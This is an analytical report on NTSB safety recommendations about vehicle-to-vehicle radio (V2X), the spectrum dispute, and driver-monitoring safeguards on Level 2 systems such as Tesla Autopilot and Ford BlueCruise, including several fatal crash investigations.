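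The NTSB argued that the coach could have reported by radio that it had overturned. This assumes that its radio would still have worked after a 60 mph impact and a rollover. The agency's other scenario, in which only the FedEx truck broadcast that it was braking hard, is easier to believe. The NTSB said the two UPS trucks behind could then have had enough warning to make the collision much less severe. But the FedEx truck was about 165 metres ahead of the first UPS truck when it began to brake, so its brake lights may already have been in view. The UPS drivers would have learned from the radio message that this was emergency braking.

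After Mt. Pleasant, the NTSB repeated recommendations H-13-30 and H-13-31, as it had after crashes in Williston, Florida, and Rochester, Indiana. It had rated NHTSA's response to both as unacceptable since August 2018. The NTSB also asked the Department of Transportation for a national deployment plan that would settle questions about interference, radio spectrum and standards (H-22-1), and asked the FCC to protect V2X from Wi-Fi interference (H-22-6).

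### Could the technology prevent 80 percent of crashes?

Tank Transport's *NTSB Issues 2021-2022 Most Wanted List* reports that when the NTSB adopted the 2021 list, its officials said driver error caused 94 percent of crashes and collision avoidance and connected-vehicle technology could prevent about 80 percent of those. The problems with the 94 percent figure apply here too, but the 80 percent figure has a separate history.

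In a slide presentation, NTSB Board member Michael Graham traced the 81 percent figure to NHTSA's 2014 report on whether vehicle-to-vehicle radio was ready for use. NHTSA had divided crashes into 37 types by what happened just beforehand and judged that radio could address 22 of them. Graham (2021) equated this with "eliminating or mitigating" 81 percent of all light-vehicle crashes. On the same slide, he also gave 81 percent for a different population, crashes with unimpaired drivers, as the share that radio could eliminate if roadside equipment was included.

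The figure is also older than the 2014 report. In its Chesterfield report, the NTSB cited a Department of Transportation fact sheet and wrote that the technology "could address approximately 80 percent of the crash scenarios involving nonimpaired drivers". This is much more modest than the 2021 claim, since it describes the share of crashes in which a radio message might help. To prevent all of them, every vehicle would need a working radio, every warning would have to come in time, and every driver would have to react correctly. The estimate also leaves out impaired drivers, although NTSB officials said in 2021 that drunk-driving crashes kill more than 10,000 people a year.

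There is better evidence that the warnings themselves work. The Ann Arbor trial put radios in about 2,800 vehicles, and researchers observed close to 400 situations that could have led to a rear-end crash. The system alerted the driver every time, according to the NTSB's *US Department of Transportation's Vehicle-To-Everything (V2x) Communications Summit*. This result doesn't measure false alarms or how many of those drivers would have crashed without the alert.

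### The adoption problem

Automatic braking helps its owner even if no other car has it, but a radio is useful between two vehicles only if both have one. If a share *p* of vehicles have radios and vehicles meet at random, the chance that both vehicles in a meeting have radios is *p*². At 10 percent adoption, radio covers 1 percent of meetings, and at 50 percent it covers 25 percent. About 71 percent of vehicles must have radios to cover half of all meetings. Even if radio could prevent 81 percent of crashes between vehicles that both had it, 10 percent adoption would prevent less than 1 percent of all crashes between vehicles.

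This makes radio a poor purchase for the first buyers. A radio protects its new owner in only a share *p* of meetings, which is close to zero at the start. Existing owners together gain about as much from the purchase as the new owner does, but the new owner pays the whole cost. Drivers and carmakers would therefore hold back even if the technology were well worth having once everyone used it. A mandate solves this by requiring all manufacturers to install radios at the same time.

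It would still take years, because a rule like H-13-31 applies only to new vehicles. For simplicity, the table is calculated as if new vehicles replace one-fifteenth of the fleet each year, but some old vehicles stay on the road much longer than 15 years.

| Years after a mandate | Vehicles with radios | Meetings covered |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 percent | 4 percent |
| 6 | 40 percent | 16 percent |
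| 9 | 60 percent | 36 percent |
| 12 | 80 percent | 64 percent |

The Chesterfield truck dated from 2004 and the Mt. Pleasant coach from 2005, so even a mandate imposed several years before those crashes would not have covered either vehicle.

Assuming that vehicles meet at random is pessimistic in some settings. Trucks from a few large fleets share the same motorways at night, so if two or three companies installed the technology, it could cover many of the encounters that matter to them. This is why the NTSB could say after the Mt. Pleasant crash that not all vehicles would need it.

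The formula also leaves out roadside equipment. If a share *r* of junctions have radios, a vehicle with a radio benefits at all of them, whatever other drivers have bought, so the share of passes through junctions that are covered is *p* × *r*. With radios at a quarter of junctions and in 10 percent of vehicles, that share is 2.5 percent. This is still small, but a highway authority can raise *r* on its own, and each new roadside radio gives drivers more reason to buy a vehicle radio.

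Vehicles can also receive warnings over mobile networks, which don't need the 5.9 GHz band. ITS America (2025), a group that promotes transport technology, points out that road operators, fleets and consumer vehicles already use V2X services over ordinary 4G and 5G networks. These services can warn of roadworks or a crash some way ahead. For a collision seconds away, the NTSB insists on very fast and reliable messages, which is why there is a dedicated band.

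### NHTSA's proposal and the fight over the band

NHTSA's proposal, published on 12 January 2017, would have required vehicle-to-vehicle radio in all new light vehicles under a standard, FMVSS 150. The requirements were built around DSRC, and any other technology would have had to work with it. NHTSA received 492 comments, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2023). Most of the organisations that commented supported a mandate, while most of the individuals worried about hacking, privacy or the health effects of radio waves.

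The NTSB supported the proposal but objected that it left out heavy vehicles. The rule would not have covered the bus and truck at Chesterfield or the coach and three trucks at Mt. Pleasant.

NHTSA then took no further regulatory action for years, while some companies turned to C-V2X. In March 2019 the NTSB told the Department of Transportation not to put DSRC "on hold while waiting for the next emerging technology to arrive". On 18 November 2020 the FCC gave the lower 45 MHz of the band to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed uses. It kept the upper 30 MHz for transport but required its users to move from DSRC to C-V2X. The NTSB dates this 60 percent cut to May 2021, when the rule appeared in the Federal Register.

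The FCC had a reasonable case, which it restated in *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024). The whole band had been reserved for transport for 20 years, and the promised DSRC services had not arrived. Other technology already provided, or could provide, some of the safety features. Wi-Fi could use the frequencies immediately, and the extra spectrum allowed wider channels and gigabit speeds.

The NTSB replied partly by explaining why so few vehicles had radios. In 2021 it interviewed people in government, industry and universities, who blamed uncertainty about spectrum, interference and regulation. That uncertainty explains the later years better than the earlier ones, because the FCC did not propose sharing the band with Wi-Fi until 2013. Transport had 14 years of undisturbed use before then and still deployed very little. The adoption arithmetic explains the low take-up better, because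 it implies that few people would buy radios voluntarily even if the band were certain to stay reserved. Low take-up was therefore only weak evidence that the technology had no value, though it strongly suggested that reserving a band without a mandate would not get radios into cars.

The NTSB cited tests by NHTSA, Ford and a carmakers' research group as showing that interference from Wi-Fi in the neighbouring frequencies would leave safety-critical V2X "severely compromised and ineffective", whichever standard vehicles used. The FCC's main protection was to restrict the new Wi-Fi to indoor use. Because walls weaken the signal, it let indoor devices leak a hundred times as much power (20 decibels more) into the vehicles' frequencies as the limit for the adjacent, older Wi-Fi band allows. In March 2024 the FCC rejected an industry request for a stricter limit. It has also asked for comments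 on full-power outdoor use, a question its 2024 rules left open.

ITS America and the association of state highway officials went to the federal appeals court in Washington to recover the lower 45 MHz, but the court ruled for the FCC in 2022. NHTSA withdrew its proposal on 20 November 2023, citing the new standard and the smaller band. The agency still said V2X held "tremendous promise", but it no longer assumed that there should be a federal standard. Less than a month later, the NTSB retired the list on which it had asked NHTSA to restart the rulemaking.

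### Deployment without a mandate

The FCC adopted final rules for C-V2X on 20 November 2024. The rules give priority to messages that protect life, followed by other public safety messages and then everything else. The FCC (2024) allowed DSRC licences to run no later than 14 December 2026, so DSRC, the standard on which NHTSA based its 2017 proposal, will soon lose access to the band.

This has not removed all doubt about which technology will last. C-V2X exists in several versions, and the chipmaker Autotalks told the FCC that three successive releases could not work with one another. The FCC declined to choose a version and said it expected the industry to make all equipment compatible. Relying on that expectation is risky because a radio's usefulness depends on how many others it can communicate with.

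The Department of Transportation published a national plan, *Saving Lives with Connectivity*, in August 2024. The department aimed to have V2X on 20 percent of the national highway system and at 25 percent of signalled junctions in the 75 largest metropolitan areas by 2028, according to RCR Wireless' *DoT releases national V2X plan*. Nationwide deployment would follow by 2036. The NTSB had requested this kind of plan in H-22-1, but the plan is not binding, and the department can't resolve the spectrum and interference questions without the FCC.

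The plan's targets for roads are also easier to meet than anything that depends on carmakers. Fierce Network's *Will nationwide V2X gain traction in the U.S.?* quotes a consultant who wondered whether carmakers would take part at all. Public agencies can equip more junctions with radios, but without a rule from NHTSA they have little control over how many cars have them.

Activity in 2025 and 2026 has mostly been small in scale. In 2025, Georgia's transport department equipped a downtown district with permanent C-V2X roadside radios. 5GAA, an association of car and telecoms companies, called the district the first "Day One Deployment District" and estimated that nationwide deployment would cost $6.5 billion (5GAA's *C-V2X Technology Reaches U.S. Milestone with the First "Day One Deployment District"*). In 2026, the federal government offered up to $5 million in total for prototypes that combine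 radio with automated driving, with proposals due by 28 September (U.S. Department of Transportation's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone*).

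## Safeguards on driver-assistance systems

Few American cars have V2X radios, but many have partial driving automation (Level 2), which manufacturers introduced without a federal standard for how it should work. After fatal Tesla crashes in 2016 and 2018, the NTSB asked for limits on where drivers can use these systems and for better checks that drivers are watching the road. It left both requests off its 2021 Most Wanted List, and by March 2026 NHTSA had set no standard for either.

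### Why drivers stop watching

When a Level 2 system is on, the driver has almost nothing to do, but must notice whatever the system misses and take over at once. Decades of research in several industries have shown that people are bad at this kind of monitoring. Every uneventful mile also gives the driver another reason to trust the system, although its limitations haven't changed.

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) summarises studies of ordinary driving. Drivers using Level 2 systems were more likely to handle phones and screens than when driving manually, and they looked away from the road for longer. In one study, drivers using systems that require hands on the wheel got a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. In an IIHS survey of owners of three makes, between 12 and 52 percent, depending on the make, were comfortable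 treating their car as fully self-driving. Differences among the owners may account for some of this gap, but its size suggests that design and marketing matter.

In the list's 2019–2020 fact sheet, the NTSB cited a 2018 study by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a motoring research charity, which found that many drivers misunderstood safety technologies and relied on them too heavily. In response, the NTSB called for better driver education.

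Education won't help much if drivers know the limits and stop paying attention anyway. The NTSB went too far in 2026 when it wrote that unfamiliarity with the system had not been a factor in any of its Level 2 investigations, because its report on the first of them found "a lack of understanding of system limitations". But inattention better explains the later crashes.

### Williston and Mountain View

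On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph near Williston, Florida, with Tesla's Level 2 system, Autopilot, switched on. An oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car passed under the trailer, which sheared off the car's roof and killed its driver. Both drivers could see far enough to have prevented the crash, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

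Autopilot did not slow the car, and neither the collision warning nor the automatic braking activated. Tesla had designed the warning and braking systems to recognise vehicles ahead in the same lane. This was normal at the time, because none of the companies NHTSA contacted had designed automatic braking for crossing traffic in models up to 2016.

The driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of those 37 minutes, or about 1 percent. In its manual, Tesla told owners to use Autopilot only on highways and limited-access roads (which drivers enter and leave by ramps). The car could identify the type of road it was on, but Tesla had not programmed it to prevent the use of Autopilot on other roads.

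The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". Autopilot's design contributed, because it let the car driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. Christopher Hart, by then a former NTSB chairman, added that few owners read the manual, and that this road was "arguably a highway" anyway. He also thought the name "Autopilot" might make people think they did not need to pay attention.

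On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was approaching a fork on a motorway in Mountain View, California, when Autopilot steered it out of its lane and into the paved triangle between the main road and an exit. The driver, who had probably been playing a game on his phone, did not respond, and the car hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. He died of his injuries.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* gives the probable cause as a steering error by Autopilot, due to the system's limitations, and the driver's distraction and over-reliance on the system. Tesla's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" contributed to the crash. The state had not repaired the crash cushion after an earlier collision, and the Board said the driver would probably have survived if it had, according to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash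 tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*.

After the Mountain View crash, but before the Board issued its findings on it, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a semitrailer crossing the road in Delray Beach, Florida, much as another had at Williston (NTSB, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*). By the time of the Delray Beach crash, Tesla had shortened how long drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before Autopilot warned them.

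### What the NTSB asked for

The table gives the main requests from Williston (2017) and Mountain View (2020). "Six manufacturers" means those selling Level 2 cars in 2017: Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo.

| Number | Recipient | Request | On the 2021 list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-17-37 | Department of Transportation | Define the data needed to understand automated control systems in a crash | Yes |
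| H-17-38 | NHTSA | Develop a method to verify that Level 2 systems have safeguards limiting their use to the conditions they were designed for | No |
| H-17-39 | NHTSA | Use the data definition as a benchmark for new vehicles with automated control systems, and make the data readily available to investigators and regulators | No |
| H-17-40 | NHTSA | Define a standard format for reporting, and require manufacturers to report incidents, crashes and miles driven with the systems on | No |
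| H-17-41 | Six manufacturers | Build in safeguards that limit the systems to the conditions they were designed for | No |
| H-17-42 | Six manufacturers | Sense the driver's engagement more effectively, and alert drivers who are not engaged | No |
| H-20-2 | NHTSA | Evaluate whether Autopilot's limits, foreseeable misuse and use outside its intended conditions pose an unreasonable risk, and make Tesla correct any safety defect | No |
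| H-20-3 | NHTSA | Work with SAE International, an engineering standards body, on performance standards for driver monitoring in Level 2 vehicles | No |
| H-20-4 | NHTSA | Then require monitoring that meets those standards in all new Level 2 passenger vehicles | No |

H-17-42 criticized the usual method of driver monitoring, which measured the small turning force of a hand on the steering wheel. A driver can supply that force while looking at a phone. Cameras that track the eyes or head were the obvious alternative, and Cadillac already used one on its 2018 CT6.

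### What the list left out

The NTSB issued seven new recommendations after the Williston crash, but only H-17-37, which asked the department to define the crash data, reached the 2021 list. It was of limited use without H-17-39, the request to get new cars to record that data.

The NTSB's Mountain View investigation produced nine recommendations, according to ISHN, a safety trade magazine. Five of them were on the Most Wanted List: H-20-1, on ratings tests, and four about phones, which appeared under "Eliminate Distracted Driving". In H-20-8, for instance, the NTSB asked phone makers to disable distracting functions by default in a moving vehicle. The NTSB left out the four recommendations about Level 2 systems (H-20-2, H-20-3, H-20-4 and H-20-7, a companion request to SAE International), so the list did not address the car's failure to detect that the driver had stopped supervising it.

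The highway entries also include none of the recommendations from the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle with more advanced automation killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was distracted. Those recommendations, H-19-47 to H-19-52, were mostly about making companies show that their testing was safe before using public roads (the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*).

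Earlier editions contained little more on these safeguards. The NTSB announced the 2017–2018 list ten months before it issued the Williston recommendations. The 2019–2020 fact sheet has no request about driver monitoring or limits on use, and Williston is not among its related reports. In April 2019 testimony to Congress, the agency discussed automated vehicles separately from the list, under "Other Highway Safety Issues", and complained that federal guidance did not cover Level 2 (the NTSB's *Testimony before the Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure*).

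Neither the 2021 list nor the entry's web page explains the omissions, so any reason is an inference. Staff may have seen Level 2 as a convenience feature that did not belong under collision avoidance, although the web page cites the Mountain View crash. Or the NTSB may have favoured problems where recipients of its recommendations had done too little, and in 2021 it rated NHTSA's response on driver monitoring as acceptable. This second explanation can't account for the absence of H-17-38, which NHTSA had asked the NTSB to close.

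The NTSB left the requests off the list but did not drop them. In its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), it sent NHTSA the open recommendations on automated vehicles and stressed driver engagement and appropriate conditions of use.

### NHTSA, Tesla and the recall

NHTSA first investigated Autopilot after Williston and closed the case without finding a defect. In its reply on Mountain View, NHTSA (2020) said that no further defect investigation was warranted and asked the NTSB to close H-20-2. It argued that Level 2 systems need an attentive driver and are not meant to relieve the driver of responsibility.

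That correctly describes the driver's duty, but H-20-2 was about foreseeable misuse. A manufacturer can expect some drivers to neglect that duty, and can make neglecting it easier or harder.

NHTSA had better arguments against H-17-38. The relevant conditions include weather, light, traffic and road type. The systems differ widely, and manufacturers can change them overnight with a software update. Federal standards must be objective and practicable, but a system that works only on mapped roads might not switch on at a test track. NHTSA called the goal "potentially impractical" and asked the NTSB to close this request too.

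These are good reasons to doubt that one test could cover every condition, but they are much weaker objections to checking road type alone, which was the issue at Williston. An inspector could drive onto an unsuitable road and see whether the system switches on.

In 2026 the NTSB rated five of the six manufacturers' responses to H-17-42 as acceptable and one as unacceptable, without naming the manufacturer. The unacceptable response was probably Tesla's, because Chairman Robert Sumwalt said in 2020 that the other five had replied to the Williston recommendations and Tesla had not. After the Williston crash, Tesla varied the timing of its hands-off warnings by road type, but drivers could still use Autopilot wherever the lane markings were good enough.

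NHTSA changed its mind about investigating in August 2021, when it opened a new defect investigation after several Teslas on Autopilot had hit stationary emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and sent out a software update with more alerts and checks. This was close to what the NTSB had asked for in H-20-2. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. In 2026 it also began an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage of a defect investigation, of Tesla's more ambitious "Full Self-Driving" feature, which still requires supervision.

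A recall can address one company's design, but it does not set a requirement for how well other manufacturers' monitoring must work. NHTSA was still researching that question. It told the NTSB in July 2025 that SAE International had shown little interest in helping to write a standard, and that NHTSA had enough expertise to write one alone.

### Ford's BlueCruise

Two crashes in 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise killed three people and raised the question of whether the safeguards the NTSB had wanted since 2017 were enough. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but only on mapped, limited-access highways, and a camera monitors their eyes. The NTSB acknowledged that Ford had included safeguards the agency had recommended to other manufacturers.

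On 24 February 2024, in San Antonio, Texas, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway at night. The Ford was doing about 75 mph, and neither its driver nor the car braked. The Honda's driver died. Eight days later, in Philadelphia, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, and both of their drivers died. In each case, a vehicle ahead of the Ford had swerved out of the way just before the crash.

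The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash to the driver's distraction, probably by the navigation screen, and his over-reliance on BlueCruise. It attributed the Philadelphia crash to the driver's alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, along with probable phone use and over-reliance on the system. It also named Ford's design as a contributing factor in the Philadelphia crash because BlueCruise had allowed excessive speed. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, Newsday reported.

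The camera missed the distraction for two reasons. First, it alerted the driver only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a brief glance at the road restarted the count. At 75 mph, a car covers about 168 metres in five seconds. If a half-second glance is enough to restart the count, a driver could look away for 4.5 seconds out of every five, or 90 percent of the time, and never get an alert.

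Second, the system could mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road. Investigators seated a man in a parked Mach-E, in roughly the same position as the Philadelphia driver, and had him hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When he looked at the phone, the system classified him as looking through the windscreen, whether he held the phone upright or sideways.

The car also protected drivers less than they might have assumed. Ford had designed the cruise control so that above 65 mph it would not slow for a vehicle its sensors had never detected moving, because signs and bridges could trigger false braking. The manual did not mention this threshold. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, could in principle respond, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems to do so in conditions like these. Yet Ford allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph,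 even though at night, above 65 mph, only the driver could be relied on to avoid hitting a stationary car.

The NTSB says FMVSS 127 covers such situations, but the standard's no-contact tests stop at 62 mph. A car that meets the standard could still hit a stationary vehicle if it was travelling at 75 mph, though at a reduced speed.

European rules on driver monitoring are stricter. The EU has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026. To earn a top rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, a car must warn a driver who looks away from the road for three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds in any thirty. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The driver in the 90 percent example would get a warning almost immediately.

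In March 2026 the NTSB replaced H-20-3 and H-20-4 with H-26-4, which asks NHTSA to require driver monitoring that adds up short glances and distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone. The NTSB asked Ford to make the same improvements (H-26-5), to keep automatic braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to restrict speeding (H-26-6). It also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on Level 2 systems as a whole, including their maximum speeds (H-26-1). The NTSB closed the two older requests as "acceptable" because NHTSA's research was continuing, although no standard existed.

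Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that it would seriously consider the recommendations, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. This response doesn't answer the NTSB's criticism of how Ford designed the system. NHTSA has also been investigating BlueCruise (Carrier Management (2026)).

### Does driver assistance make driving safer?

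Manufacturers argue that driver assistance prevents more crashes than it causes. Tesla publishes figures showing far fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot on than the US average. But drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile with or without it, and Teslas are newer than the average car. A fair comparison would match similar cars on similar roads. In 2024, IIHS reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. The NTSB's investigations show how these systems fail, but a handful of fatal crashes can't establish how often they fail, so the investigations can't settle the question either.

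The NTSB saw this gap in 2017, when it asked in Recommendation H-17-40 for reports of both crashes and miles driven. NHTSA met part of the request in June 2021 with a standing general order that requires manufacturers to report certain crashes that happen while a Level 2 system is in use or shortly afterward. The order does not collect mileage, so its data cannot be used to calculate a crash rate. In 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order, giving companies more time to report and no longer requiring a report on a Level 2 crash only because a vehicle was towed.

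Even the crash count is unreliable, because a manufacturer can report only the crashes it hears about. Ford's cars did not transmit data showing that an airbag had gone off, and the NTSB learned of the San Antonio crash after 19 days and the Philadelphia crash after 30. A company whose cars send back more data will report more crashes, and its cars may look more dangerous for that reason alone.

Better records would sometimes help manufacturers. In July 2026, a Tesla driver who had crashed in Katy, Texas, was found to have overridden the system. Without data on who or what was in control, such a crash could easily be blamed on the automation.

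In its 2026 report, the NTSB closed H-17-37, H-17-39 and H-17-40 as unacceptable and replaced them with H-26-3, in which it asked NHTSA to make new Level 2 cars record how their systems were operating. It rated NHTSA's response to H-26-3 as unacceptable from the day it issued the request. Under another new request, H-26-2, cars would notify their manufacturers of reportable crashes. Even if NHTSA carried out both requests, nobody could calculate a crash rate, because neither covers the miles driven with the systems on.
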